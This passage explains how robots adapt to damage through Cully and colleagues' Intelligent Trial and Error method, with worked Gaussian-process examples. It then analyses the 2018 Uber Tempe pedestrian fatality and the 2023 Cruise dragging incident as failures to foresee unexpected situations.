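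Damaged robots usually diagnosed the fault with self-monitoring sensors, then switched to a contingency plan, or handler, that someone had written for it. Cully and colleagues object that the sensors are expensive and that the approach fails if the diagnosis is wrong or nobody wrote a suitable plan. They cite Apollo 13 as an example of a missing plan. With their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, the robot finds out which movements still work without diagnosing what broke.

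### A map of thousands of gaits

The robot has three motors in each of its six legs. Thirty-six numbers define a gait by setting how far, when and for how long the joints move. Each can take 21 values, so there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible settings, far too many to search after an accident.

The engineers therefore do most of the searching before the robot goes into use. They describe each gait by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 kinds of gait, and they make a map with one cell for each. An algorithm called MAP-Elites then fills the map, using a simulation of the undamaged robot:

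1. It generates 400 random gaits, simulates each for five seconds and stores it in the matching cell, along with the distance covered.
2. It copies a randomly chosen gait from the map and gives each of the 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing.
3. It simulates the copy and finds the matching cell. If that cell is empty or holds a slower gait, it stores the copy there.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has tried 40 million gaits, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer.

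The finished map contained about 13,000 gaits. *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-Based Online Adaptation in Robotics* describes some that such a repertoire can include: a tripod gait, a jumping gait that uses all the legs at once, and a limp on five legs. An ordinary search for the fastest gait would discard the limp, but MAP-Elites compares each gait only with others of its kind, so it keeps the limp. The map can therefore contain a gait that suits a missing leg even if the engineers never simulated or thought of that damage.

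### How the robot chooses a gait to try

The speeds in the map come from an intact robot, so many are wrong after an injury. The robot corrects them with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates values at untested points from results at similar points and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. After t trials, the predicted speed of a gait x is

μₜ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p)

- P(x) is the speed of gait x in the simulation.
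- m lists the speeds the robot measured in its t trials, and p lists the speeds the map predicted for those gaits, so m − p lists the map's errors.
- k lists how similar x is to each tested gait, and the ᵀ turns this column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works.
- K is a table of the similarities among the tested gaits, with a small allowance for measurement noise. Multiplying by its inverse, K⁻¹, prevents two trials of nearly the same gait from counting as separate evidence.

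Similarity is 1 for identical gaits and falls towards 0 as the difference between gaits grows. With the hexapod's settings, two gaits have a similarity of about 0.75 if one leg's time on the ground differs by 25 percentage points, and about 0.39 if it differs by 50.

The uncertainty σₜ(x) follows from the same quantities:

σₜ²(x) = 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k

It starts at 1 for every gait and falls towards 0 for gaits that the robot has tested. The robot next tries whichever gait has the highest value of

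μₜ(x) + κσₜ(x)

The constant κ sets how strongly the robot favours gaits whose speed is uncertain. Cully and colleagues set it low, at 0.05, because most of the exploration had already taken place in simulation. The robot stops searching when its best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait, or after 20 trials.

### Three trials with invented numbers

Suppose the robot has lost its middle left leg and its map contains only four gaits. Gaits A and B rely on that leg and have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. Gaits C and D barely use it and have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. All other similarities are zero, and there is no measurement noise. The table gives the predicted speeds in metres per second, with an asterisk where the robot has measured the speed.

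| Gait | Map | After trial 1 | After trial 2 | After trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10* | 0.10* | 0.10* |
| B | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20* | 0.20* |
| D | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.24* |

All four gaits are equally uncertain at first, so the robot tries A, which has the highest predicted speed. It manages only 0.10, which is 0.30 less than predicted. The prediction for B falls by 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24, although the robot has not tried B.

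With the bonus for uncertainty, C now scores 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, D scores 0.33 and B scores 0.17. The robot tries C and measures 0.20. This is 0.10 less than predicted, so the prediction for D falls by 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, to 0.23. Ninety per cent of 0.23 is 0.207, slightly more than the robot's best speed so far, so it continues. It tries D, measures 0.24 and stops, because no gait now has a higher predicted speed.

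In the real map, one trial noticeably changes the predictions for about 10% of the gaits, so a few trials can rule out thousands.

### What happened on the damaged robot

Cully and colleagues tested six conditions on a physical hexapod. In each condition, they ran the method five times with each of eight separately generated maps, for a total of 240 runs. They compared the method with a standard hand-designed tripod gait, in which three legs push while the other three swing forward.

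| Condition | Tripod gait (m/s) | Gait found, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damage conditions, the robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds to adapt. The slowest 5% of runs took more than 134 seconds. Only two of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials. With a leg missing, the robot walked almost as fast as an intact robot using the tripod gait, but only about two thirds as fast as an intact robot using the best gait the method found for it.

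Cully and colleagues also removed parts of the method in simulation to see which mattered most, testing it with each of the robot's six legs missing in turn. Among the techniques they compared, Bayesian optimisation is the general name for the cycle of predicting, testing and updating, while a policy gradient makes small changes to a gait and follows those that improve it.

| Method | After 17 trials (m/s) | After 150 trials (m/s) |
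|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choice from the map | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian optimisation with the map but not its speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient with the map | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian optimisation without a map | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient without a map | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Random choices from the map did surprisingly well, so most of the recovery came from the map's repertoire of gaits. The Gaussian process and the predicted speeds together made the robot about a quarter faster after 17 trials. Without a map, the robot had not found a good gait after 150 trials.

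A second set of tests used an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. Cully and colleagues damaged the arm in 14 ways, for example by fixing one joint at 45 degrees, and ran the method 15 times for each. In 12 conditions, every run brought the gripper to within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre, typically in fewer than 11 trials. In the other two, only 60% and 80% of runs succeeded, because the postures the arm needed were outside the map. If the map contains no behaviour that works with the damage, the robot cannot adapt.

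### What the engineers had prepared

The engineers expected damage but wrote no handler for any particular kind. Their method is therefore a general response, like slowing down when something is unclear, but it also keeps the robot doing its job. The robot selects a gait already found in simulation, so this isn't quite evidence that a machine can invent behaviour on the spot, which some of the survey's optimists hoped for.

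The repertoire has to vary in a useful way, but the method does not seem to depend on a lucky choice of how to sort the gaits. Sorting them by how long each leg touches the ground might prepare the robot for leg injuries in particular, so Cully and colleagues also simulated the method with six measures drawn at random from a list of 63, which included energy use and body tilt. They got much the same results.

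The robot also needs to measure its own success. The hexapod used a depth camera to estimate how far it had walked in five seconds. The software starts looking for a new gait when performance drops by an amount the user has chosen. It would not react to a cracked leg that still worked normally, but it reacts to a large enough drop whether damage or the surroundings caused it. In simulations of a robot with a missing leg, the software also used maps made on flat ground to find fast gaits on slopes of up to 10 degrees, in fewer than 15 trials.

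The camera gave absurd distance readings when the robot flipped over, sometimes several metres, so the engineers counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero. They had foreseen that some trials would end in a fall, even though they had not listed the kinds of damage that might cause one.

Finally, failed trials must do little harm. A small robot on a laboratory floor can usually fall and try again. Even so, Cully and colleagues compared the methods in simulation, partly because so many physical trials would have repeatedly worn out or broken the robot.

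### A robot that works out its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson took a different approach, in which the robot diagnosed the damage without a list of faults. Their four-legged robot generated 15 competing models of its own body. It then made the movement for which the models' predictions differed most and used the measured tilt of its body to improve them. After 16 such movements, it used the best model to search for a gait.

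After the researchers removed part of one leg, the robot's estimates of that leg's length were wrong by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 centimetres for two versions that chose movements at random. Bongard, quoted in Scientific American, says the number of movements matters because a planetary rover that tries hundreds of thousands of them "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

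A model of its body lets the robot design a gait that nobody has stored, but only if the model can represent the damage. Once the robot was damaged, its software could change the sizes of the limbs in the model but not how they were connected, so it could not have accurately represented a jammed motor. Cully's robot does not need to describe the damage, but it can use only the gaits in its map.

Researchers still use body models. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) uses a fast dynamic model to find gaits for a hexapod with one or two missing legs and leaves partial leg damage to future work. Cully's hexapod adapted to a half-length leg with the same map and rules it used for a missing leg.

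### Legged robots in 2025 and 2026

Cully's laboratory has since removed the need for a simulator. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025), a real four-legged robot learned its repertoire from five hours of movement. In tests with real damage, the method did better than the alternatives in three of five cases, and in one run the robot recovered within eight trials. But some of its gaits relied on the same legs, so they were vulnerable to the same damage. People also had to define which body positions were safe and carry the robot back when it left the training area.

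A larger change is to adapt continuously, without a separate search. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one neural network in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The network receives a record of recent movements and their results and adjusts its commands as that record grows, so it needs no threshold for deciding that something has gone wrong.

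Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a real four-legged robot while it was walking. It tipped forward, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two to three seconds, although the training had included no three-legged robots. When they removed its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before finding that large swings of the thighs would move it forward. In another test, the robot had to walk on two legs without ankle motors. It fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third.

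This is much faster than the hexapod's 66 seconds, although the robots and injuries differ too much for a direct comparison. The preparation was also much larger, because training took about 500 times as much computing as training a controller for one robot, and people had to design the range of bodies by hand.

The original method's short trials can also be misleading, because a gait may work for a few seconds and then gradually turn the robot off course. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) simulated gaits over longer periods in advance and used the results to interpret short trials on a simulated hexapod. The robot also started each trial from wherever the last one had left it, as it would have to outside a laboratory.

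Kim compared this method with a simplified version of Cully's in 108 tasks. With Kim's method, the final gait scored 0.106 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines speed, straightness, energy use and stability, and the share of runs that ended with a very poor gait was 27.8 percentage points lower. But it scored only 0.086 higher than keeping the old gait, which implies that the simplified version did slightly worse than no adaptation. This is weak evidence against Cully's original method, which had 13,000 gaits to choose from instead of 24, but it shows that trial and error with a poor repertoire can leave a robot worse off.

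In *Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for damaged soft robots with no repertoire, the robot measures its old gait after the damage and keeps it as a permanent fallback in case it finds nothing better in the nine trials.

Kim's method requires information about which leg is damaged and how, and its advance simulations included the same three types of damage as the tests, but on other legs. It therefore brings back the diagnosis and the list of faults that Cully and colleagues wanted to avoid. According to *FT-WBC* (2026), earlier learned controllers that keep four-legged robots walking after joint failures also cover predefined sets of faults. In Beggs and Tucker's terms, such faults are known unknowns.

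### Aircraft and cars

An aircraft can't stop and try a dozen ways of flying, so researchers look for responses that work while it stays in the air. *MAVEN* (2026) describes a controller that infers a loss of thrust from the aircraft's recent movements and compensates for it. In simulation, it kept a 330-gram quadrotor on course when one of its four rotors had lost up to 60% of its thrust. *Robust Adaptive Sliding-Mode Control for Damaged Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2026) describes a controller that likewise adjusts its corrections continuously to offset damage.

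A robot's body can also help it adapt to damage. *Self-excited actuation enables adaptive and resilient flapping-wing flight* (2026) compares two ways of driving the wings of a small robot mounted on a vertical track. With conventional synchronous drive, the robot could not lift off after the researchers cut its wings in half. The self-excited drive adapted to wing damage without any change to its control settings. The track held the robot upright, so the test did not show whether it could keep its balance.

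Diagnosis is still useful when designers know which fault to expect. The drone in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) detects a failed rotor, then adjusts its control and route planning to compensate. It flew through cluttered rooms and forests without a map. Cully and colleagues criticised this two-stage approach of diagnosing a fault and then responding to it, but it suits a fault that is easy to identify and leaves no time for experiments.

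A car at speed has little time for experiments. One trial on the hexapod took about eight seconds, in which a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 240 metres. The car would travel almost two kilometres during a typical recovery of 66 seconds. If a tyre bursts, the car cannot test steering left and then steering right, because the first test may cause a collision.

Success is also harder to measure for a car. The hexapod can detect within five seconds that it is walking badly, but a car can drive smoothly towards a person its software has failed to recognise, and its performance may not drop until it hits them.

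Engineers can still give a car a repertoire of fallbacks, compare them in simulation, and have the software, or perhaps a language model, choose one without trying the others on the road. Once the car has stopped, it could test at walking pace whether it can still steer to the verge. This test is safe only if the car can detect anyone in its way.

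## The Uber collision of 2018: a pedestrian the software could not represent

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian and did not plan to slow down until 0.2 seconds before impact.

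The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### How the software predicted movement

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It predicted the object's path from the object's recent positions, called its tracking history, and a goal typical of its class. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

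The software assigned no goal to an object it classified as "other". It assumed that the object would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The software also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from the person's speed and direction if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history.

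| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Along the left lane or stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
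| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The car was slowing slightly at the end because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

Herzberg walked steadily from left to right, but none of these predictions had her crossing the road. After each change of class except the last, the software treated her as stationary because it had no history for the new class. If the class then lasted long enough for a history to form, the software gave her the goal of a vehicle or a cyclist and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. At the last change, 1.2 seconds before impact, it immediately gave her a cyclist's goal and predicted that she would be in the car's own lane.

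The NTSB's measurements allow a rough estimate of what the software could have predicted from the history it discarded. Herzberg was about 3 metres from the central reservation when the radar first detected her. She had moved about 3 metres farther when she entered the left lane 1.7 seconds later. That lane was 4.1 metres wide, so at the same pace she would cross it in about 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane 1.6 seconds before the car reached her. The software located her partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact.

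A program that had kept both positions could therefore have predicted the collision 3.9 seconds ahead, when the car was 74 metres away. Even under Uber's limits on braking, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software first planned to avoid the pedestrian, by steering around her on the right. Because it had just reclassified her as "other", it assumed she would stay where she was. She kept walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room to pass.

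### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could take over during this pause, but the software did not alert the operator when it began.

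After the pause, the car braked if it could prevent the collision by braking within the limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. It did not brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so it responded most weakly in the most dangerous situations, including Herzberg's. In her case, the pause lasted from 1.2 seconds to 0.2 seconds before impact.

Removing the pause would not have prevented the collision. The car had 1.2 seconds left, and if its braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the limit of 7. By a rough calculation, it would still have hit her at over 30 miles an hour, compared with the actual 39. Most of the useful time had passed before the software detected an emergency.

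Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. Such braking can cause a rear-end collision. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind, though the annex does not record how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

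### The disabled brakes and the operator

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because braking 1.4 seconds before impact slowed it enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.

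The remaining safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

Uber put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two. Uber's cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

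The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone was distracting her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a failure to guard against their complacency, all of which resulted from an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

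In *Death By Uber 4*, a human factors critique, Green objects to putting the operator first among the causes. He argues that anyone would lose vigilance after completing the same route more than 70 times without incident. The NTSB partly supports him, since it concluded that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures. Uber's emergency design nevertheless depended on an operator doing this.

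### Who had foreseen it

Uber's staff knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Trainee operators practised for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The city counted 66 pedestrians on the same stretch of road in one day in June 2018, although a nearby concert may have raised the number.

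The event was therefore not an unknown unknown for the company. It was not a known unknown in Beggs and Tucker's sense either, because the software had no goal for a person crossing there. If the knowledge never reached the engineers who wrote the prediction software, the event was what Simpson calls an unknown known. If they knew and left such pedestrians to the operator, the omission was deliberate. In both cases, the event would count as a known hazardous scenario under ISO 21448.

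The event was unexpected for the running software in both of the ways that Marron and colleagues describe. The software had no representation of a person intending to cross there, and although it had a class for pedestrians, it failed to match Herzberg to that class.

*NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, argues that a proper search for hazards would surely have exposed the unsuitable categories, since pedestrians are a known group of vulnerable road users. It could also have revealed the missing goal, but only if the engineers had also asked what the software would do if it misclassified the person.

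### Changing labels as a warning

Within three seconds, the software changed its label for the pedestrian from a vehicle to something else, back to a vehicle and then to a bicycle. Real objects do not change this way, so the changing labels showed that the software had failed to identify what it was tracking. Contradictory modes reveal a similar failure in the racing car, but here the labels conflicted over time. The software treated each new label as a correction and discarded the record that would have revealed the conflict.

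*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes how to use this kind of evidence in simple checks on a model's output. When an object detector's boxes around cars flicker in and out from one video frame to the next, the checks flag the sequence as a probable error. They compare the detector's outputs over time and do not rely on its confidence scores, so they can catch mistakes that it makes with high confidence. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) cites the Tempe crash as a failure to give a pedestrian one consistent class, and proposes a formal language for stating requirements that span several frames.

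A runtime monitor could have counted the changes in Herzberg's label and triggered a general response, such as slowing down. The label had changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact. If the car had then braked at 2 metres per second squared, roughly as a driver does for a distant red light, it would have slowed to 20 miles an hour by the point of impact and arrived there about 1.3 seconds later than it did. Herzberg would have walked about 2 metres further by then and probably been clear of the car.

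The monitor would need to link the successive labels to one object. Otherwise it would record several short-lived objects with one label each. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports a similar weakness in simulation, where a controller braked 0.6 seconds late on average after it briefly lost an obstacle and then treated it as new.

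### Uber's changes

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with new software that kept an object's tracking history when its class changed and could predict pedestrians crossing anywhere on the road. Uber removed action suppression, let the car increase its braking four times as fast, and allowed it to brake hard even when that would only soften an impact. It also put a second person back in each car and monitored the driver's attention.

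After the collision, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority, so the technical problems that had led it to disable Volvo's system were solvable.

Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked more than 4 seconds before it. The company also reported no increase in false hard braking, but its tests at the time were run at no more than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop, which is weak evidence about a car travelling at 45 miles an hour.

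### Braking for an obstacle without a class

Most of these changes help once the software has recognised a pedestrian or a cyclist. A more general remedy is to have the software avoid any solid object that is in the car's path or moving towards it. This requires the object's position and movement but not its class, so it would also cover the unidentified object in the plant yard.

A car that brakes for unidentified obstacles will sometimes brake for nothing, because sensors also report obstacles that are not there. Engineers can set the balance by comparing the harm from each mistake. Suppose they judge hitting a person to be 1,000 times as bad as braking hard for nothing. Braking hard is then better whenever the chance that the obstacle is a person exceeds 1 in 1,001. Gentle braking does less harm when it is unnecessary, so it is justified on even weaker evidence. However, stopping can also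 harm people outside the car, and in the Cruise collision of 2023 the fallback after the stop did further harm.

*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tests a system in which radar locates a possible obstacle and the camera checks only whether something is there, without identifying it. The system braked in all 33 staged sessions with a real threat, but also in all three without one. Its developers expect that a stricter threshold would greatly reduce the false braking but miss some real obstacles.

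*Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the same tradeoff for cones and barriers. Higher thresholds almost eliminated false detections, but the detector missed more real objects.

A low rate of false alarms can still be too high if danger is rare. The robot in *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models* (2026) tracks points in its camera images to estimate how soon it will hit something. It raised a false alarm in 190 of 40,104 safe frames, or 0.47%. But only 482 frames were dangerous, and it detected 185 of them, so about half of its alarms were false. The missed frames matter less if the robot has already begun to swerve, but in one of the seven recordings that contained danger, it raised no correct alarm.

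Other researchers train detectors to mark objects that belong to no known class. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) tested how well methods could find items such as chairs, buckets and surfboards in lidar scans of real roads. The methods did badly, and often labelled large unfamiliar objects as pedestrians or vehicles with high confidence. The best scored 5.17% on average precision, which measures how well a method ranks points on unfamiliar objects above all other points.

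A year later, Li, Xiang and colleagues raised that score to 61.31% in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). They made training examples by lifting random patches of road surface in recorded scans into irregular bumps. The detector thus learned from obstacles that belonged to no class, without anyone having to list the objects it might meet.

This is a large improvement, but the detector is not yet good enough to control the brakes alone. When set to find 95% of the points on strange objects, it also marks 3.3% of ordinary points. In a scan of about 100,000 points, with perhaps 40 on a strange object, it would mark 38 points correctly and about 3,300 wrongly.

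Grouping the points into objects removes many of the errors. Judging from its scores, Li and colleagues' method marks about 0.4 false objects for every real one, compared with about 23 for one of the simple methods Nekrasov and colleagues tried. But both methods found only about a quarter of the real objects, counting an object as found if the marked points matched its outline closely enough. A car might still brake for an object whose outline was wrong, so it would probably miss fewer than three quarters of obstacles entirely.

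Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas looking again can reduce both. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes software that looks more closely at the parts of the image where an undetected object would change the car's decision. It also rechecks any detected object that is making the car brake. In one example, the first look missed a car parked partly in the lane with a person standing at its open boot, and the second look found it in time to slow down. In another, the car was about to brake hard because one oversized box had been drawn around several distant vehicles, and the second look replaced it with separate boxes that required no braking. The second look also uses a detector, so it misses the object if that detector fails to recognise it too.

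## The Cruise collision of 2023: a fallback that caused harm

On 2 October 2023, another car threw a woman into the lane of a driverless taxi in San Francisco. The taxi could not classify her but braked anyway, which Uber's car had failed to do in Tempe. It braked too late, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

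The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the car's data. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with much of Exponent's blacked out. According to Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the two reports into a single timeline and advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

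### The collision

At 9:29 p.m., the empty taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both set off across the junction. A pedestrian then stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event |
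|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the taxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The taxi hits her |
| 0.23 | Slowing | Its left front wheel runs over her |
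| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 to 8.8 | Up to 7.7 | It pulls over, dragging her about 20 feet |

The taxi's software correctly predicted that the pedestrian would be out of its lane in time, so the taxi more than doubled its speed while she was still crossing. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A slower car would also have had more time to respond to what happened next.

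The taxi was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan. By 4.8 seconds before the taxi's own impact, the predicted paths of the two indicated a collision, but the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the taxi's own path. It apparently had no way to represent a crash between two other road users.

When the pedestrian landed in its lane, the taxi was 21.5 feet from the point where it hit her. Exponent calculated that a braking command at that moment would have barely prevented contact. The software sent the command about half a second later.

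### Why the car moved again

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how the software responded to collisions. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was, depending on what it had hit, which part of the car had made contact and how severe the collision seemed. After a frontal collision with a person, the taxi should have stayed put, but the software classified this as a side collision and directed the car to pull over. Its designers presumably reasoned that someone who strikes the side of a car ends up next to it, so the car can drive away from them.

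The software used the object's tracked position just before the impact to work out where contact had occurred. Tracking had become unreliable within a second of the Nissan's collision, as the pedestrian tumbled over its bonnet and roof. She then lay on the road near the taxi's bumper, where the relevant lidar sensors could hardly detect her. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

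The taxi did not need to recognise her as a pedestrian to respond correctly, because its collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person. Exponent therefore ruled out the intermittent classification as a cause of the second movement. Braking for any solid object helps with the problem in Uber's software, which lacked a stable class for the person in front of it, but not with the problem in Cruise's, which had the person's position wrong.

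A map error also contributed. The taxi was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane and was already there, with a bicycle lane to its right. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the taxi's position and looked for another. With a correct map, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was, even though its software had misclassified the collision.

The software also sent a request for help to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona but did not wait for a reply. Staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

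### Signs of an obstruction

Several signals indicated that something was underneath the taxi. Its anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel ran over the pedestrian. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds after impact, a wheel was spinning because her body was resisting the car's movement, and the traction control system responded.

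By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel had turned noticeably more or less than the others. The software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car and stopped the car three seconds later. Otherwise, the pullover might have continued for up to 100 feet. A fallback for faulty equipment ended the harm that a fallback for minor collisions was causing, although neither was designed for a person under the car.

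Wheelspin alone could mean a wet road, and a lost track could mean that someone had walked behind a van. Together they were much stronger evidence that the taxi had hit the pedestrian, because it had tracked her for over half a minute, lost her a few feet away and then hit something. A runtime monitor that recorded these events could have blocked any further movement until a person had looked at the video.

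### What Cruise had and had not foreseen

In Beggs and Tucker's terms, a side collision was a known unknown, and Cruise had written a handler for it. The handler ran as designed, but no side collision had occurred. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, so the weakness was the kind ISO 21448 covers. No default response took over because the software had wrongly matched the event to the side-collision handler.

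Cruise employees discussing the crash called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that it is quite foreseeable for a car to throw a pedestrian into another lane. Designers could also have started from the harm and asked what would happen if the car moved with someone underneath, such as a cyclist who had slid there or a child who had crawled after a ball.

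Cruise estimated from its driving records and simulations that its collision software might lead to another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash to show that the rate was lower than that. Cruise had driven just over five million. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such crash in five million miles was about 5% to 39%, so the company may have been only slightly unlucky.

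### Would a human driver have done better?

In Cruise's defence, the Nissan had a human driver, who hit the pedestrian without braking and fled. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would never have happened without that driver, but that this was "only part of the story".

Exponent assessed the first impact separately from the dragging and concluded that a reasonable driver in the taxi's place would probably have hit the pedestrian too. People typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and would then have needed at least 1.1 seconds more to stop, but the taxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

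Adding up these times makes the driver's task look slightly harder than it was, because a braking car takes longer to reach the point of impact. The taxi covered about 23 metres in those 2.9 seconds. A driver who saw the Nissan hit her and responded in two seconds would have stopped in about 20 metres, while one who took three seconds would have reached her before braking. Exponent's conclusion is therefore reasonable for an average driver but not for a quick and attentive one. It is even weaker for a computer, which had about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan's collision to start braking and still stop the taxi in time.

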